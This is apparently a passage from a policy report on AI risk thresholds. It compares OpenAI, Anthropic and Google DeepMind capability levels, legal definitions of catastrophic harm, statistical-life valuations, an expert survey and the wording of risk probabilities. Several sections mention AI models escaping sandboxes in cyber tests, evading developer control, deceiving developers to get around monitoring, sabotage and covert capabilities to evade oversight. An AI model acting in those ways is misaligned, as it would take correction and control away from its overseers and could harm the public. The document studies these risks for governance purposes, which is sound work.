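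Whether Tier 2 in cyber is as dangerous as Tier 2 in biology depends on the number of attempts, their success rate and the harm per attack, which the tiers leave out. Cyberattacks happen constantly, while Anterola and colleagues put the modern base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero. A rare attack that could kill millions may be worse than frequent, expensive ones, but someone has to estimate both risks before saying so.

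### Levels that record doubt

A label can also stand for different amounts of evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. In between, its engineers had to plan for a Critical model without knowing whether Astra was one.

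Companies often assign a level before tests clearly show that a model has reached it. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence", and Anthropic provisionally declared, as a precaution, that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower weapons threshold. This is a sensible way to run a safety programme, but it makes the label an upper limit on what the model might do, whereas a label that follows a clear test result is closer to an estimate. Two capabilities rated "High" in the same safety report, one on each basis, are therefore not necessarily equally advanced.

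The evidence on Astra also shows how much judgement goes into applying the definitions of capability levels. In the tests OpenAI describes, the model broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, in both cases using flaws it had discovered. The Critical level requires zero-days in "many" hardened critical systems, or novel attacks from start to finish. It is debatable whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many", and OpenAI based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole.

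*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum review, called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. Astra reached the Critical threshold less than seventeen months after OpenAI published it. OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation, along with a *Safety overview* (2026). This does not show that OpenAI would release a model at Critical in biology behind similar safeguards.

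### Similar words at two companies

The three companies' wording is most similar for the lower biological threshold. OpenAI refers to novices with a basic relevant background, Anthropic to people with, for example, undergraduate science degrees, and Google DeepMind to actors with low to medium resources. Anterola and colleagues think a common threshold is more feasible here than elsewhere, but they describe the convergence as "only textual".

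The remaining differences could matter. Resources and expertise are separate, and a model might help a wealthy amateur far more than a biology graduate with no money. OpenAI's threshold requires only that the novice can create the threat, while Anthropic's also includes deploying it. The companies also compare the model's help with different baselines, such as the tools available in 2021 or a world without generative AI.

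In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both treated models as having reached their capability thresholds, but in November Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its own. Gemini may have been less capable in biology. Google DeepMind may also have set a higher threshold or wanted stronger evidence that a model had reached it. The same evaluators would have to judge one model against all three thresholds to separate these explanations.

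Careful reading can sometimes show that two thresholds differ. A model that could run laboratory equipment and make a known, regulated pathogen with no human help would be Critical at OpenAI, but it wouldn't meet Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which requires the ability to develop new ones. A model that could do all of a company's AI research at four times the cost of its human staff would qualify at Anthropic, which accepts any cost within a factor of five, but Google DeepMind requires the cost to be approximately comparable.

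OpenAI's wording also varies between documents. *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High as including models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. The framework mentions zero-days only under Critical, although that criterion is more demanding because it covers zero-days of every severity in many systems.

Two companies could also agree on where the danger starts and still respond differently when a model gets there. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At the novel weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but can't commit to following them alone.

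### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Two releases in April 2026 provide a rare direct comparison, because both models attacked the same 32-step cyber range. Anterola and colleagues report the results:

| | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 23 April | 7 April |
| Average steps completed | 22 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Full attacks completed | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
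| Company's cyber threshold | High, crossed | none |
| Response under the company's framework | new safeguards, a restricted-access programme, published results | none |

Mythos Preview completed the attack three times as often, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it met OpenAI's definition of High, but only GPT-5.5 crossed a formal company threshold. A comparison based on thresholds crossed would therefore rank GPT-5.5 as the more dangerous model in cyber, which the test results don't support. Anthropic may still have taken precautions with Mythos Preview, since the policy is only one part of its safety work.

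The results don't firmly support the reverse conclusion either. The models tied on average steps. Even if their true success rates were equal, ten attempts each would produce a gap at least as large as 2 against 6, in either direction, about one time in six (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.17). An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview by the UK's AI Security Institute had found 3 completions out of 10 instead of 6. The evidence does show a difference in policy. Two models that both completed the attack got opposite treatment because one company had set a threshold and the other hadn't.

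### Converting speed into accumulated progress

Anterola and colleagues try to convert between the companies' thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's Critical level includes AI progress at five times its 2024 speed "for several months". Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace of progress, which it defines as two years of normal progress in one year. Google DeepMind gives no number.

A month of normal progress can serve as the common unit. If progress runs at *k* times the normal rate for *m* months, it covers *km* months' worth, of which *m* would have happened anyway. The extra progress is

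(*k* − 1) × *m*

- OpenAI, taking "several months" as three: (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 extra months
- Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 extra months

So the two thresholds agree on accumulated gain, assuming that "several" months means three and that both companies start from the same normal rate. If "several" meant six, OpenAI's figure would be 24.

That assumption has become harder to defend. Anterola and colleagues used version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If that fastest rate were 1.5 times the average, progress would have to reach three times the average, and a year at that pace would yield 24 extra months of progress. OpenAI's fivefold speed would then need to last six months to produce the same gain.

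Anterola and colleagues match the thresholds on gain, then propose a common floor for speed of at least five times the trend, sustained for at least three months. They test Mythos Preview against this floor using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161, a rise of 16 points in 134 days. They take the normal rate from an earlier pair of Anthropic models, where a 16-point rise took 357 days. Progress to Mythos Preview was therefore 2.66 times the normal rate (357 ÷ 134), well short of the fivefold floor.

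Matching on speed and matching on gain give different answers:

| Case | Extra months of progress | At least 2 times normal speed | At least 5 times normal speed | At least 12 extra months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times for 3 months | 12 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 times for 12 months | 12 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 times for 12 months | 36 | yes | no | yes |
| Mythos Preview, 2.66 times for 134 days | 7.3 | yes | no | no |

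The progress up to Mythos Preview was faster than Anthropic's doubling but slower than OpenAI's fivefold rate. The total gain falls short of both, because 134 days at that speed produce only 7.3 of the 12 extra months. Making up the rest would take about 85 more days at the same pace. These comparisons don't settle whether Mythos Preview crossed Anthropic's actual threshold, which also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the speed-up.

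The starting point also matters, because a short burst of progress looks worse when measured by speed than by total gain. Counting from Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only 61 days before Mythos Preview, raises the speed to 3.29 times normal but reduces the gain to 4.6 months.

The third row of the table shows a problem with the proposed floor. A company that progressed at four times the normal speed for a year would gain three extra years of progress without ever reaching the floor. Anterola and colleagues intend the floor as a minimum that every company has already implicitly accepted, and it does work in that role. Five times the normal speed for three months, followed by nine months at normal speed, adds up to two years' progress in one, which meets Anthropic's definition. But a company can far exceed Anthropic's definition without reaching the floor, so the two thresholds aren't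 interchangeable.

Which measure is better depends on why fast progress is dangerous. OpenAI worries that new capabilities will emerge faster than its oversight can identify them, which is a reason to track speed. Someone more worried about one company or country getting far ahead of everyone else should track the accumulated gain.

"2.66 times as fast" also compares two differences in index score, so it is meaningful only if a point near 150 represents as much progress as a point near 130. Anterola and colleagues find the trend close to a straight line and treat it as linear, but note that one should take logarithms if scores grow exponentially. Doing so for the same four scores would lower the ratio to 2.26. Both figures lie between two and five, so the verdicts in the table's speed columns don't change, but this choice alone could determine whether a model closer to a threshold passes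 or fails.

### What a common hazard scale would need

Most proposals for comparing companies start from a shared test. For cyber, Anterola and colleagues suggest requiring stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the whole 32-step attack within a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). The rule needs a fixed budget because models succeed more often with more tokens. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have triggered stronger safeguards under this rule.

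Anterola and colleagues state the rule in terms of a confidence interval whose lower end must be above zero, to avoid acting on one lucky run. That condition adds nothing, because with the kind of interval they choose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering it in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. They want the number of attempts fixed in advance, but it would also have to be the same for every company.

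For biology they conclude that nobody can yet set such a floor. Frontier models already beat experts on a test of practical virology knowledge, by about 52% to 22%. The test can still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, but expert-level performance on it can't serve as the trigger. There are no accepted estimates of how much AI helps with the harder stages of an attack, which are obtaining materials, stabilising the agent and delivering it. Their floor for AI research is a rate of progress that isn't tied to any harm. The three floors would let a regulator compare companies on one risk at a time, but they wouldn't help Kestrel's company choose between biology and cyber.

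*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a broader plan, under which all the leading developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of agreed capability limits. OpenAI has left the limits open. It would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one common gauge alongside other tests. Regulators could use perplexity to decide when to look more closely, much as they use training compute now. But it measures general ability, and two models with equal scores could differ greatly in how much they help someone make a weapon.

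Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a scale of hazard, because its critical levels for CBRN, cyber and manipulation all refer to additional expected harm "at severe scale", an outcome that different domains could share. But the level descriptions don't quantify that harm, so nobody outside the company can check that the amount is the same for all three.

Turning shared labels into a shared scale would first require defining what makes two levels equal. For example, a cyber level and a biology level could count as equal if they carried the same yearly probability that use of the model contributes to an event that kills more than a thousand people. This definition counts only deaths, so the scale would also need a second measure for financial losses or an exchange rate between money and deaths.

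The definition would also have to specify the conditions of release, because they change how much harm the same model can do. Developers would then need evidence connecting test results to the chosen outcome, and such evidence is lacking in biology. Finally, the ratings should be testable. If two independent teams regularly assigned different levels to the same model, the scale would be no better than the labels it replaced.

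A company could already try a more modest version by describing its cyber and biology tiers to a panel of experts and asking them to merge the two lists into one ranking, assuming the same kind of release for every tier. The result would still be ordinal and would depend on who sat on the panel. Kestrel's company could use it to decide which of its two Tier 2 problems to fix first, but not how much more to spend on that problem.

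## Harm severity in deaths and dollars

To rank a cyber tier against a biology tier, a company needs a measure of how severe the resulting harm would be. Lawmakers and companies usually state severity as a number of casualties or an amount of money, without explaining how the two relate.

### What counts as catastrophic

| Text | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | catastrophic risk | death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | more than $1 billion of property damage or loss |
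| New York, RAISE Act as amended | catastrophic risk | same as California | same as California |
| EU Code of Practice | systemic risk | no figure | no figure |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | severe harm | death or grave injury of thousands | hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | catastrophic risk | no figure | no figure |

Where a text has two figures, an "or" joins them, so reaching either one is enough.

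The full definition in SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, is narrower than its two numbers. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the harm must arise from a single incident to which the model materially contributes. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
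- evade the control of its developer or user

Intangible property counts, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't.

These conditions would exclude most of the harm from Kestrel, the hypothetical hacking model. Without safeguards, criminals using it cause $600 million of damage a year through attacks that each do $5 million of damage. Even if a hundred times as many attacks brought the damage to $60 billion a year, no single incident would come near the limit unless a court treated a whole campaign as one incident. Criminals who direct Kestrel themselves also arguably provide the human oversight that excludes an attack from the second category.

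New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has nearly the same wording, taken from Senate Bill 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026). That text takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

OpenAI's limits are at least 40 times higher for casualties and 200 times higher for money. It chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles many smaller harms through other safety work. Its money limit also covers "economic damage", which is broader than damage to property.

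Anthropic says in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", not as a statute defines it. It gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples, and addresses California's SB 53 in separate documents. An attack that killed 60 people could therefore be catastrophic under SB 53 but fall far short of what Anthropic means by the word in its policy.

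The EU Code sets no amount of harm. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a company may express its estimate of severity as a range of euros, a word such as "high", or in any other adequate format. The Code is more exact about deadlines for reporting a serious incident that involved the model:

| Incident | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
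| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 |

These deadlines make more sense as a ranking of urgency than of severity, because officials may still be able to contain a cybersecurity breach. If the deadlines ranked severity, they would imply that a breach is worse than a death.

### The prices these limits would imply

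Suppose that the two limits in a definition describe equally bad harms. Dividing the money by the casualties then gives a price for each casualty:

| Definition | Casualties | Money | Implied price per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier draft | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, final | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, taking the lowest plausible figures | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |

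The first row comes from a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, written before legislators halved the casualty limit. OpenAI's price per death could be anywhere between $20 million and $500 million, because "thousands" could mean anything up to 9,999 and "hundreds of billions" anything up to $999 billion.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. California's implied price is 1.4 times that value, and OpenAI's is about seven times. At $14.2 million per death, 50 deaths would equal $710 million of damage and 2,000 would equal $28 billion.

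This comparison treats every casualty as a death, but 51 serious injuries would also meet California's limit, and SB 53 doesn't define a serious injury. The US Department of Transportation values injuries separately, using coefficients that depend on their severity (*Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*). If everyone in an incident survived, California's limits would imply a higher price for a serious injury than the department uses for a death.

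### How the government values a statistical life

The US Department of Transportation bases its figure on what people will pay for a little more safety. In an example from its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), a woman would pay $1,000 to reduce her yearly risk of death by one in 10,000. If 10,000 people each did the same, they would pay $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million.

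Most of the evidence comes from wages. Employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs, so economists compare pay across jobs with different death rates and try to remove the effects of other factors. For its 2013 guidance, the department found 15 such studies that used a complete national count of workplace deaths. It rejected six, including two with estimates of about $22 million and $36 million that it considered implausibly high. The other nine averaged $9.1 million in 2012 dollars, and later adjustments for prices and incomes have raised this to $14.2 million.

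As a matter of policy, the department uses one national value regardless of a person's age or income, although researchers have estimated separate values for many groups. The wage method assumes that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are. Still, it improved on the practice of the 1960s and 1970s, when analysts valued a life at the victim's expected earnings and so ignored most of the harm a death does to the person's family and friends.

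The department stresses that its subject is the valuation of reductions in risk, "not the valuation of life as such". Someone who accepts $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 risk hasn't agreed to die for $10 million. The department gets from a small risk to a price per life by assuming that people would pay twice as much to avoid twice the risk. By the same arithmetic, the woman in the example would pay $1 million a year to avoid a one-in-ten risk of death, which hardly anyone could afford. The guidance therefore warns against using a constant value for much larger risks. The figure also can't determine how much to spend on rescuing a particular trapped miner, because that miner no longer faces a small risk.

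This limitation affects the worst AI scenarios. A pandemic that killed a million of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would kill one person in 340. At $14.2 million per death, avoiding it would be worth about $42,000 to each resident, too large a share of most incomes for the assumption to hold. If the pandemic had only a 1% chance of happening, each resident's risk of dying would be one in 34,000, and avoiding it would be worth about $420 to each, which is within the usual range. But the calculation would still count a million deaths in one disaster as a million separate accidents and leave out any further loss from the collapse of hospitals or governments.

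Kestrel's risks are small enough for the standard method. Without safeguards, Kestrel adds $400 million of damage and two expected deaths a year. The total is $428 million at the department's value of $14 million per death, and $600 million at OpenAI's implied price of $100 million. The company can therefore add the two kinds of harm, but the total depends on which price it chooses.

### Whether an "or" reveals an exchange rate

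Dividing one limit by the other assumes that the people who wrote the definition had a trade-off between lives and money in mind. For SB 53, the argument runs as follows:

1. The drafters had a single level of badness in mind, and each limit marks the point where one kind of harm reaches it.
2. So 50 casualties with no damage are as bad as $1 billion of damage with no casualties.
3. Badness rises in proportion to the number of casualties and to the amount of damage.
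4. So one casualty is as bad as $20 million of damage.

The second step follows from the first, and the conclusion follows from the second and third. Someone who thinks deaths and dollars have no common unit would reject the first step, but there are also more ordinary reasons to doubt it.

Without the third step, the argument equates only one pair of totals. A lawmaker could think that 50 casualties are about as bad as $1 billion of damage and still deny that one casualty is as bad as $20 million, perhaps because a society absorbs small financial losses more easily than large ones.

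The usual reply is that the argument's first step is wrong. The limits only mark where a law applies, and lawmakers choose them for many reasons, including which incidents officials have time to investigate and which numbers are easy to remember. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. The statute requires large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and it caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, but none of these provisions requires anyone to trade a death for money.

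The bill's history supports this reply. By the time of a later California State Assembly analysis, legislators had lowered the casualty limit from 100 to 50 but kept the money limit at $1 billion. It seems likelier that they wanted the law to cover more incidents than that they had doubled the dollar value they placed on a casualty within a few months.

The reply is weaker for OpenAI, because its definition of severe harm affects which capabilities the company tracks and which risks its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize". If OpenAI's staff could prevent either a one-in-a-thousand chance of 2,000 deaths or the same chance of $200 billion in damage, and considered the two equally urgent because both meet the definition, they would be valuing a death at $100 million, whatever the drafters intended. The definition doesn't rank lives above money, so staff who wanted to protect lives first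 would need some other basis for doing so.

### Forty-five deaths and $900 million

An invented incident shows what a definition with an "or" leaves out. Suppose that a model evades its developer's control and causes 45 deaths and $900 million of property damage, with no other serious injuries. It meets neither of California's limits, although two less harmful incidents do:

| Incident | Deaths | Damage | Meets a limit | Total at $14.2 million per death |
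|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | $900 million | no | $1.54 billion |
| B | 51 | none | yes | $724 million |
| C | 0 | $1.01 billion | yes | $1.01 billion |

Incident A is worse than the other two at any price between about $2.5 million and $150 million per death, so this ranking doesn't depend on the transport department's exact figure. The range includes the prices implied by both versions of SB 53 and by the lowest reading of OpenAI's definition.

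If legislators had really wanted to apply a rate of $20 million, they could have added the two harms:

casualties ÷ 50 + damage ÷ $1 billion > 1

Incident A would score 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, well over the threshold. Under the enacted "or", in effect only the larger fraction counts, which is 0.9. So either the legislators had no such rate in mind or they gave up some accuracy for a simpler rule.

The simpler rule compares deaths only with a threshold in deaths and dollars only with a threshold in dollars, so it passes the test for a meaningful statement without any exchange rate. But it ignores how close an incident comes to the threshold on the other measure.

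SB 53 could still cover incident A even though it falls short of both limits, because the law defines a catastrophic risk by what could foreseeably happen, and an event that killed 45 people might easily have killed more than 50. The developer would have to report the incident in any case, because a loss of control that causes even one death or bodily injury is a "critical safety incident". If the model had instead helped someone build a weapon, that rule wouldn't apply, and the duty to report would depend on whether the risk had been catastrophic beforehand. Under the EU Code, a single death would require a report in either case.

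### One scale for ten kinds of harm

The most ambitious attempt to put different AI harms on one scale is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

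The experts considered 24 types of AI risk, but each rated severity only for those they knew well. For each type, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how much harm they expected over five years. They did this first for a "business as usual" scenario and then for one with "pragmatic", cost-effective precautions.

The levels covered ten areas of harm. Five were material: injury and death, lost money, and damage to infrastructure, property and the environment. The other five were toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, privacy, democratic norms, and human and civil rights. Social harm thus had several areas, while psychological harm had none of its own. Saeri and colleagues adapted the descriptions from earlier frameworks and tested them on six experts. The physical and financial descriptions for the top three levels were:

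| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Implied price per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | about $1 million at both ends |
| Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | $10,000 at the top |
| Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion | $100,000 at the bottom |

The last column uses the same division as before. The implied price of a death falls a hundredfold between the top of "substantial" and the top of "severe", so the scale can't be converting deaths to dollars at a constant rate. At the transport department's value, a $100 billion loss equals about 7,000 deaths, yet 7,000 deaths are only "severe" on this scale. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions within a level may not be equivalent.

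The scale also has no place for a $50 billion loss, which is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". "Catastrophic" originally started at $10 billion, but the pilot test showed that this was too low, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Saeri and colleagues raised the lower limit to $100 billion but didn't change the upper limit of "severe". The change made the implied price of a death ten times higher for a reason unrelated to the value of lives, which is good evidence that limits don't reveal exchange rates.

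Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. These were the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
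| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

With pragmatic precautions, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power.

Averaging the severity scores assumes that the five levels are equally spaced, which an ordinal scale doesn't justify. Scoring "catastrophic" as 10 instead of 5 would add five times the chance of catastrophe to each average. Centralisation of power would rise to 4.37 and competitive dynamics to 4.32, reversing their order. The last column doesn't have this problem because each figure is the probability of reaching a single level.

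But it is hard to know which outcomes those probabilities refer to. An expert who gave false information a 12.8% chance of catastrophe might have imagined a million deaths, a $100 billion loss, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. The financial threshold is far easier to reach, and Saeri and colleagues warn that some experts may have focused on it because money is easy to quantify. So the survey doesn't show that experts see a 21% chance of AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks killing a million people.

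The sample may also lean towards pessimism. The experts specialise in AI risk, some volunteered, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues present the results as a summary of expert belief and note that small changes to the descriptions could move a risk across the 10% line.

### Harms with no natural count

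The survey's scale describes harms to rights and democracy in words instead of numbers. One of its catastrophic examples is "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", which Saeri and colleagues suspect is closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also ask how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression, and think agreeing on an answer would take a separate Delphi study.

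Manipulation is hard to count even in principle. The EU Code defines it as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The number of people affected might measure the harm of manipulating populations, but not of manipulating decision-makers, because deceiving one president during a crisis could do more harm than slightly shifting the opinions of a million voters. SB 53 would cover manipulation mainly when it led to a harm already covered by the law, such as a very large fraud that a model committed without supervision.

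Lawyers often use criteria that are easier to judge than deaths or dollars. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, includes "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure but sets no amount of damage. Under draft guidance that Freshfields summarises, a disruption is irreversible if nobody can reliably restore the service without long delays, for example because a substation needs rebuilding or a hospital has lost its patient records. For fundamental rights, the test is whether a serious violation affects many people. Recovery time and the number of people affected can be measured, but a brief blackout in winter can kill more people than a long one in spring, and a violation that affects many people may be mild for each of them.

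Loss of control raises a different problem, because the harm may come much later. The EU Code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which may not hurt anyone when it happens. One solution is to treat it as an increase in the probability of later harm. Anthropic does this in its threshold for misaligned systems, which concerns sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Similarly, under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can be a critical safety incident before any harm occurs, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

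This approach converts loss of control into expected deaths or dollars, so it suits people who mainly fear what an uncontrolled model would do next. Others think permanently losing the power to decide their own future would be a grave harm even if everyone stayed safe and prosperous, and for them the conversion would leave out the main loss.

A severity scale can also have no category for the victim. The survey asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but none of its ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to use the human and civil rights column, adapting it where appropriate, but many found this difficult. They left these ratings out of their main charts and cautioned that the low scores should not be taken to mean the risk is unimportant.

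## Probability: of what, over what period, against what baseline

ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues use as a guide, defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. A probability can be ambiguous even though it seems easier to handle than severity, since 4% is twice 2% whatever the subject. "A 1% risk of catastrophe" has no fixed meaning until the speaker specifies which event would count, over what period, and per what unit (a year, a model, an attack). If the 1% means the risk that a model adds, the speaker also has to name a baseline.

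### The event, the period and the unit of exposure

If an event has the same probability *p* every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a danger has a 1% chance of occurring each year, the chance that it occurs within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Over a century it is 63%, and over the four months before a company's next release it is 0.33%. So three people could quote 0.33%, 1% and 9.6% for the same danger without disagreeing, because they are measuring it over different periods.

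The formula assumes that the yearly risk is constant, which is doubtful for AI. If the risk started at 1% and doubled every year as models improved, the five-year chance would be 28% instead of 4.9%. Independence between years is doubtful too. Suppose the 1% comes from a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and such a flaw has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The first-year risk is still 1%, but the ten-year risk is 6.5%, because nine times out of ten there is no flaw to cause a catastrophe.

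The unit of exposure can change the figure even more. Criminals using Kestrel without safeguards make 3,000 attempts a year. Of these, 4% succeed, and one in forty successes kills somebody.

| Unit of exposure | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|
| One attempted attack | 0.1% |
| One successful attack | 2.5% |
| One year of attacks | 95% |

For frequent harms, a count per year is more informative than a yearly probability, because the probability can't go above 100%. In the world without Kestrel, with 2,000 attempts and a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one death in a year is already 63%. Kestrel triples the expected number of deaths, from one to three, but raises that chance by only half.

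Aviation's limit of one in a billion is per flight-hour, so an analyst can multiply it by the hours a fleet flies. AI has no agreed equivalent. A company might measure risk per model, but a 1% risk per model becomes a 21% yearly risk if six companies each release four such models a year. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours assessing a whole company periodically over assessing a single model at its public release, at least for misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). Anthropic has moved in that direction by publishing a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Its policy requires an estimate of the risk left after safeguards, but doesn't specify the period the estimate should cover.

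The event also needs defining. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe. If such sabotage has a 2% chance of happening and would raise the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 15%, the model adds 0.2 percentage points to that risk. A report could correctly give the model's risk as 2%, the chance of sabotage, or as 0.2 percentage points, the added chance of catastrophe.

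### Words for likelihood

Most company documents use words where these numbers would go. Some of the words describe a level of risk and others a change in it:

| Source | Wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | attackers "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm | a change in probability |
| Anthropic's policy | "substantially higher odds" of a later catastrophe | a change in probability |
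| OpenAI's governance framework | abilities that could "meaningfully increase risk of severe harm" | a change in risk |
| OpenAI's governance framework | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | help given to a person |
| California's SB 53 | a "foreseeable and material" risk | a level of risk |

"Significantly more likely" could refer to a ratio or a difference. If an attacker's chance of success rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, it becomes ten times as high but increases by only nine in a million. If another attacker's chance rises from 10% to 12%, it becomes only 1.2 times as high but increases by 20,000 in a million. A safety team comparing ratios would worry about the first attacker, while a team counting likely victims would worry about the second.

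People who agree on a phrase describing a probability may have different numbers in mind. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later recalled that when he asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by the phrase, their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a key to its likelihood words, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu and colleagues asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put numbers on these words. The answers departed from the key even when readers had it in front of them. A follow-up in 24 countries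 and 17 languages, published in 2014, found that readers consistently took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the word in the sentence.

If readers of AI safety reports behave the same way, their errors will compound. Suppose a company writes that misalignment is "very unlikely", meaning 5%, and that safeguards are "very likely" to contain it, meaning 90%. The company's figure for uncontained misalignment is then 0.5%. A reader who takes the words to mean 20% and 70% gets 6%, twelve times as high.

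A company could easily adopt the IPCC's remedy of printing a probability range next to each likelihood word, but agreeing internally on the ranges would be harder.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk from misalignment in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged it "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models in use that summer. Anthropic used almost the same phrase in February 2026, and by April it was calling the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the rating to "low", as the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

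The April wording improved on the bare label, because a label can stay the same while the risk grows. If "very low" meant anything under 1%, the risk could rise ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.9%, without changing the label, while a rise from 0.9% to 1.1% would change it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the August rating on eight main claims, most of which contain a likelihood word. One is that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely". Of the four arguments supporting this claim, two reach the conclusion "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely".

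Whether four moderate conclusions justify a strong one depends on whether the arguments could all fail together. Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" 30%, and that each argument would bring a person who started at even odds down to that figure. If the arguments are independent, the odds multiply:

(15/85)² × (30/70)² ≈ 0.0057

That is a probability of about 0.6%, which most people would call very unlikely. But the arguments may share an assumption. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the oversight meant to catch them. If there is a 10% chance that this claim is wrong, and all four arguments are worthless in that case, the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.5%, nearly all of which comes from the chance that the shared assumption is wrong.

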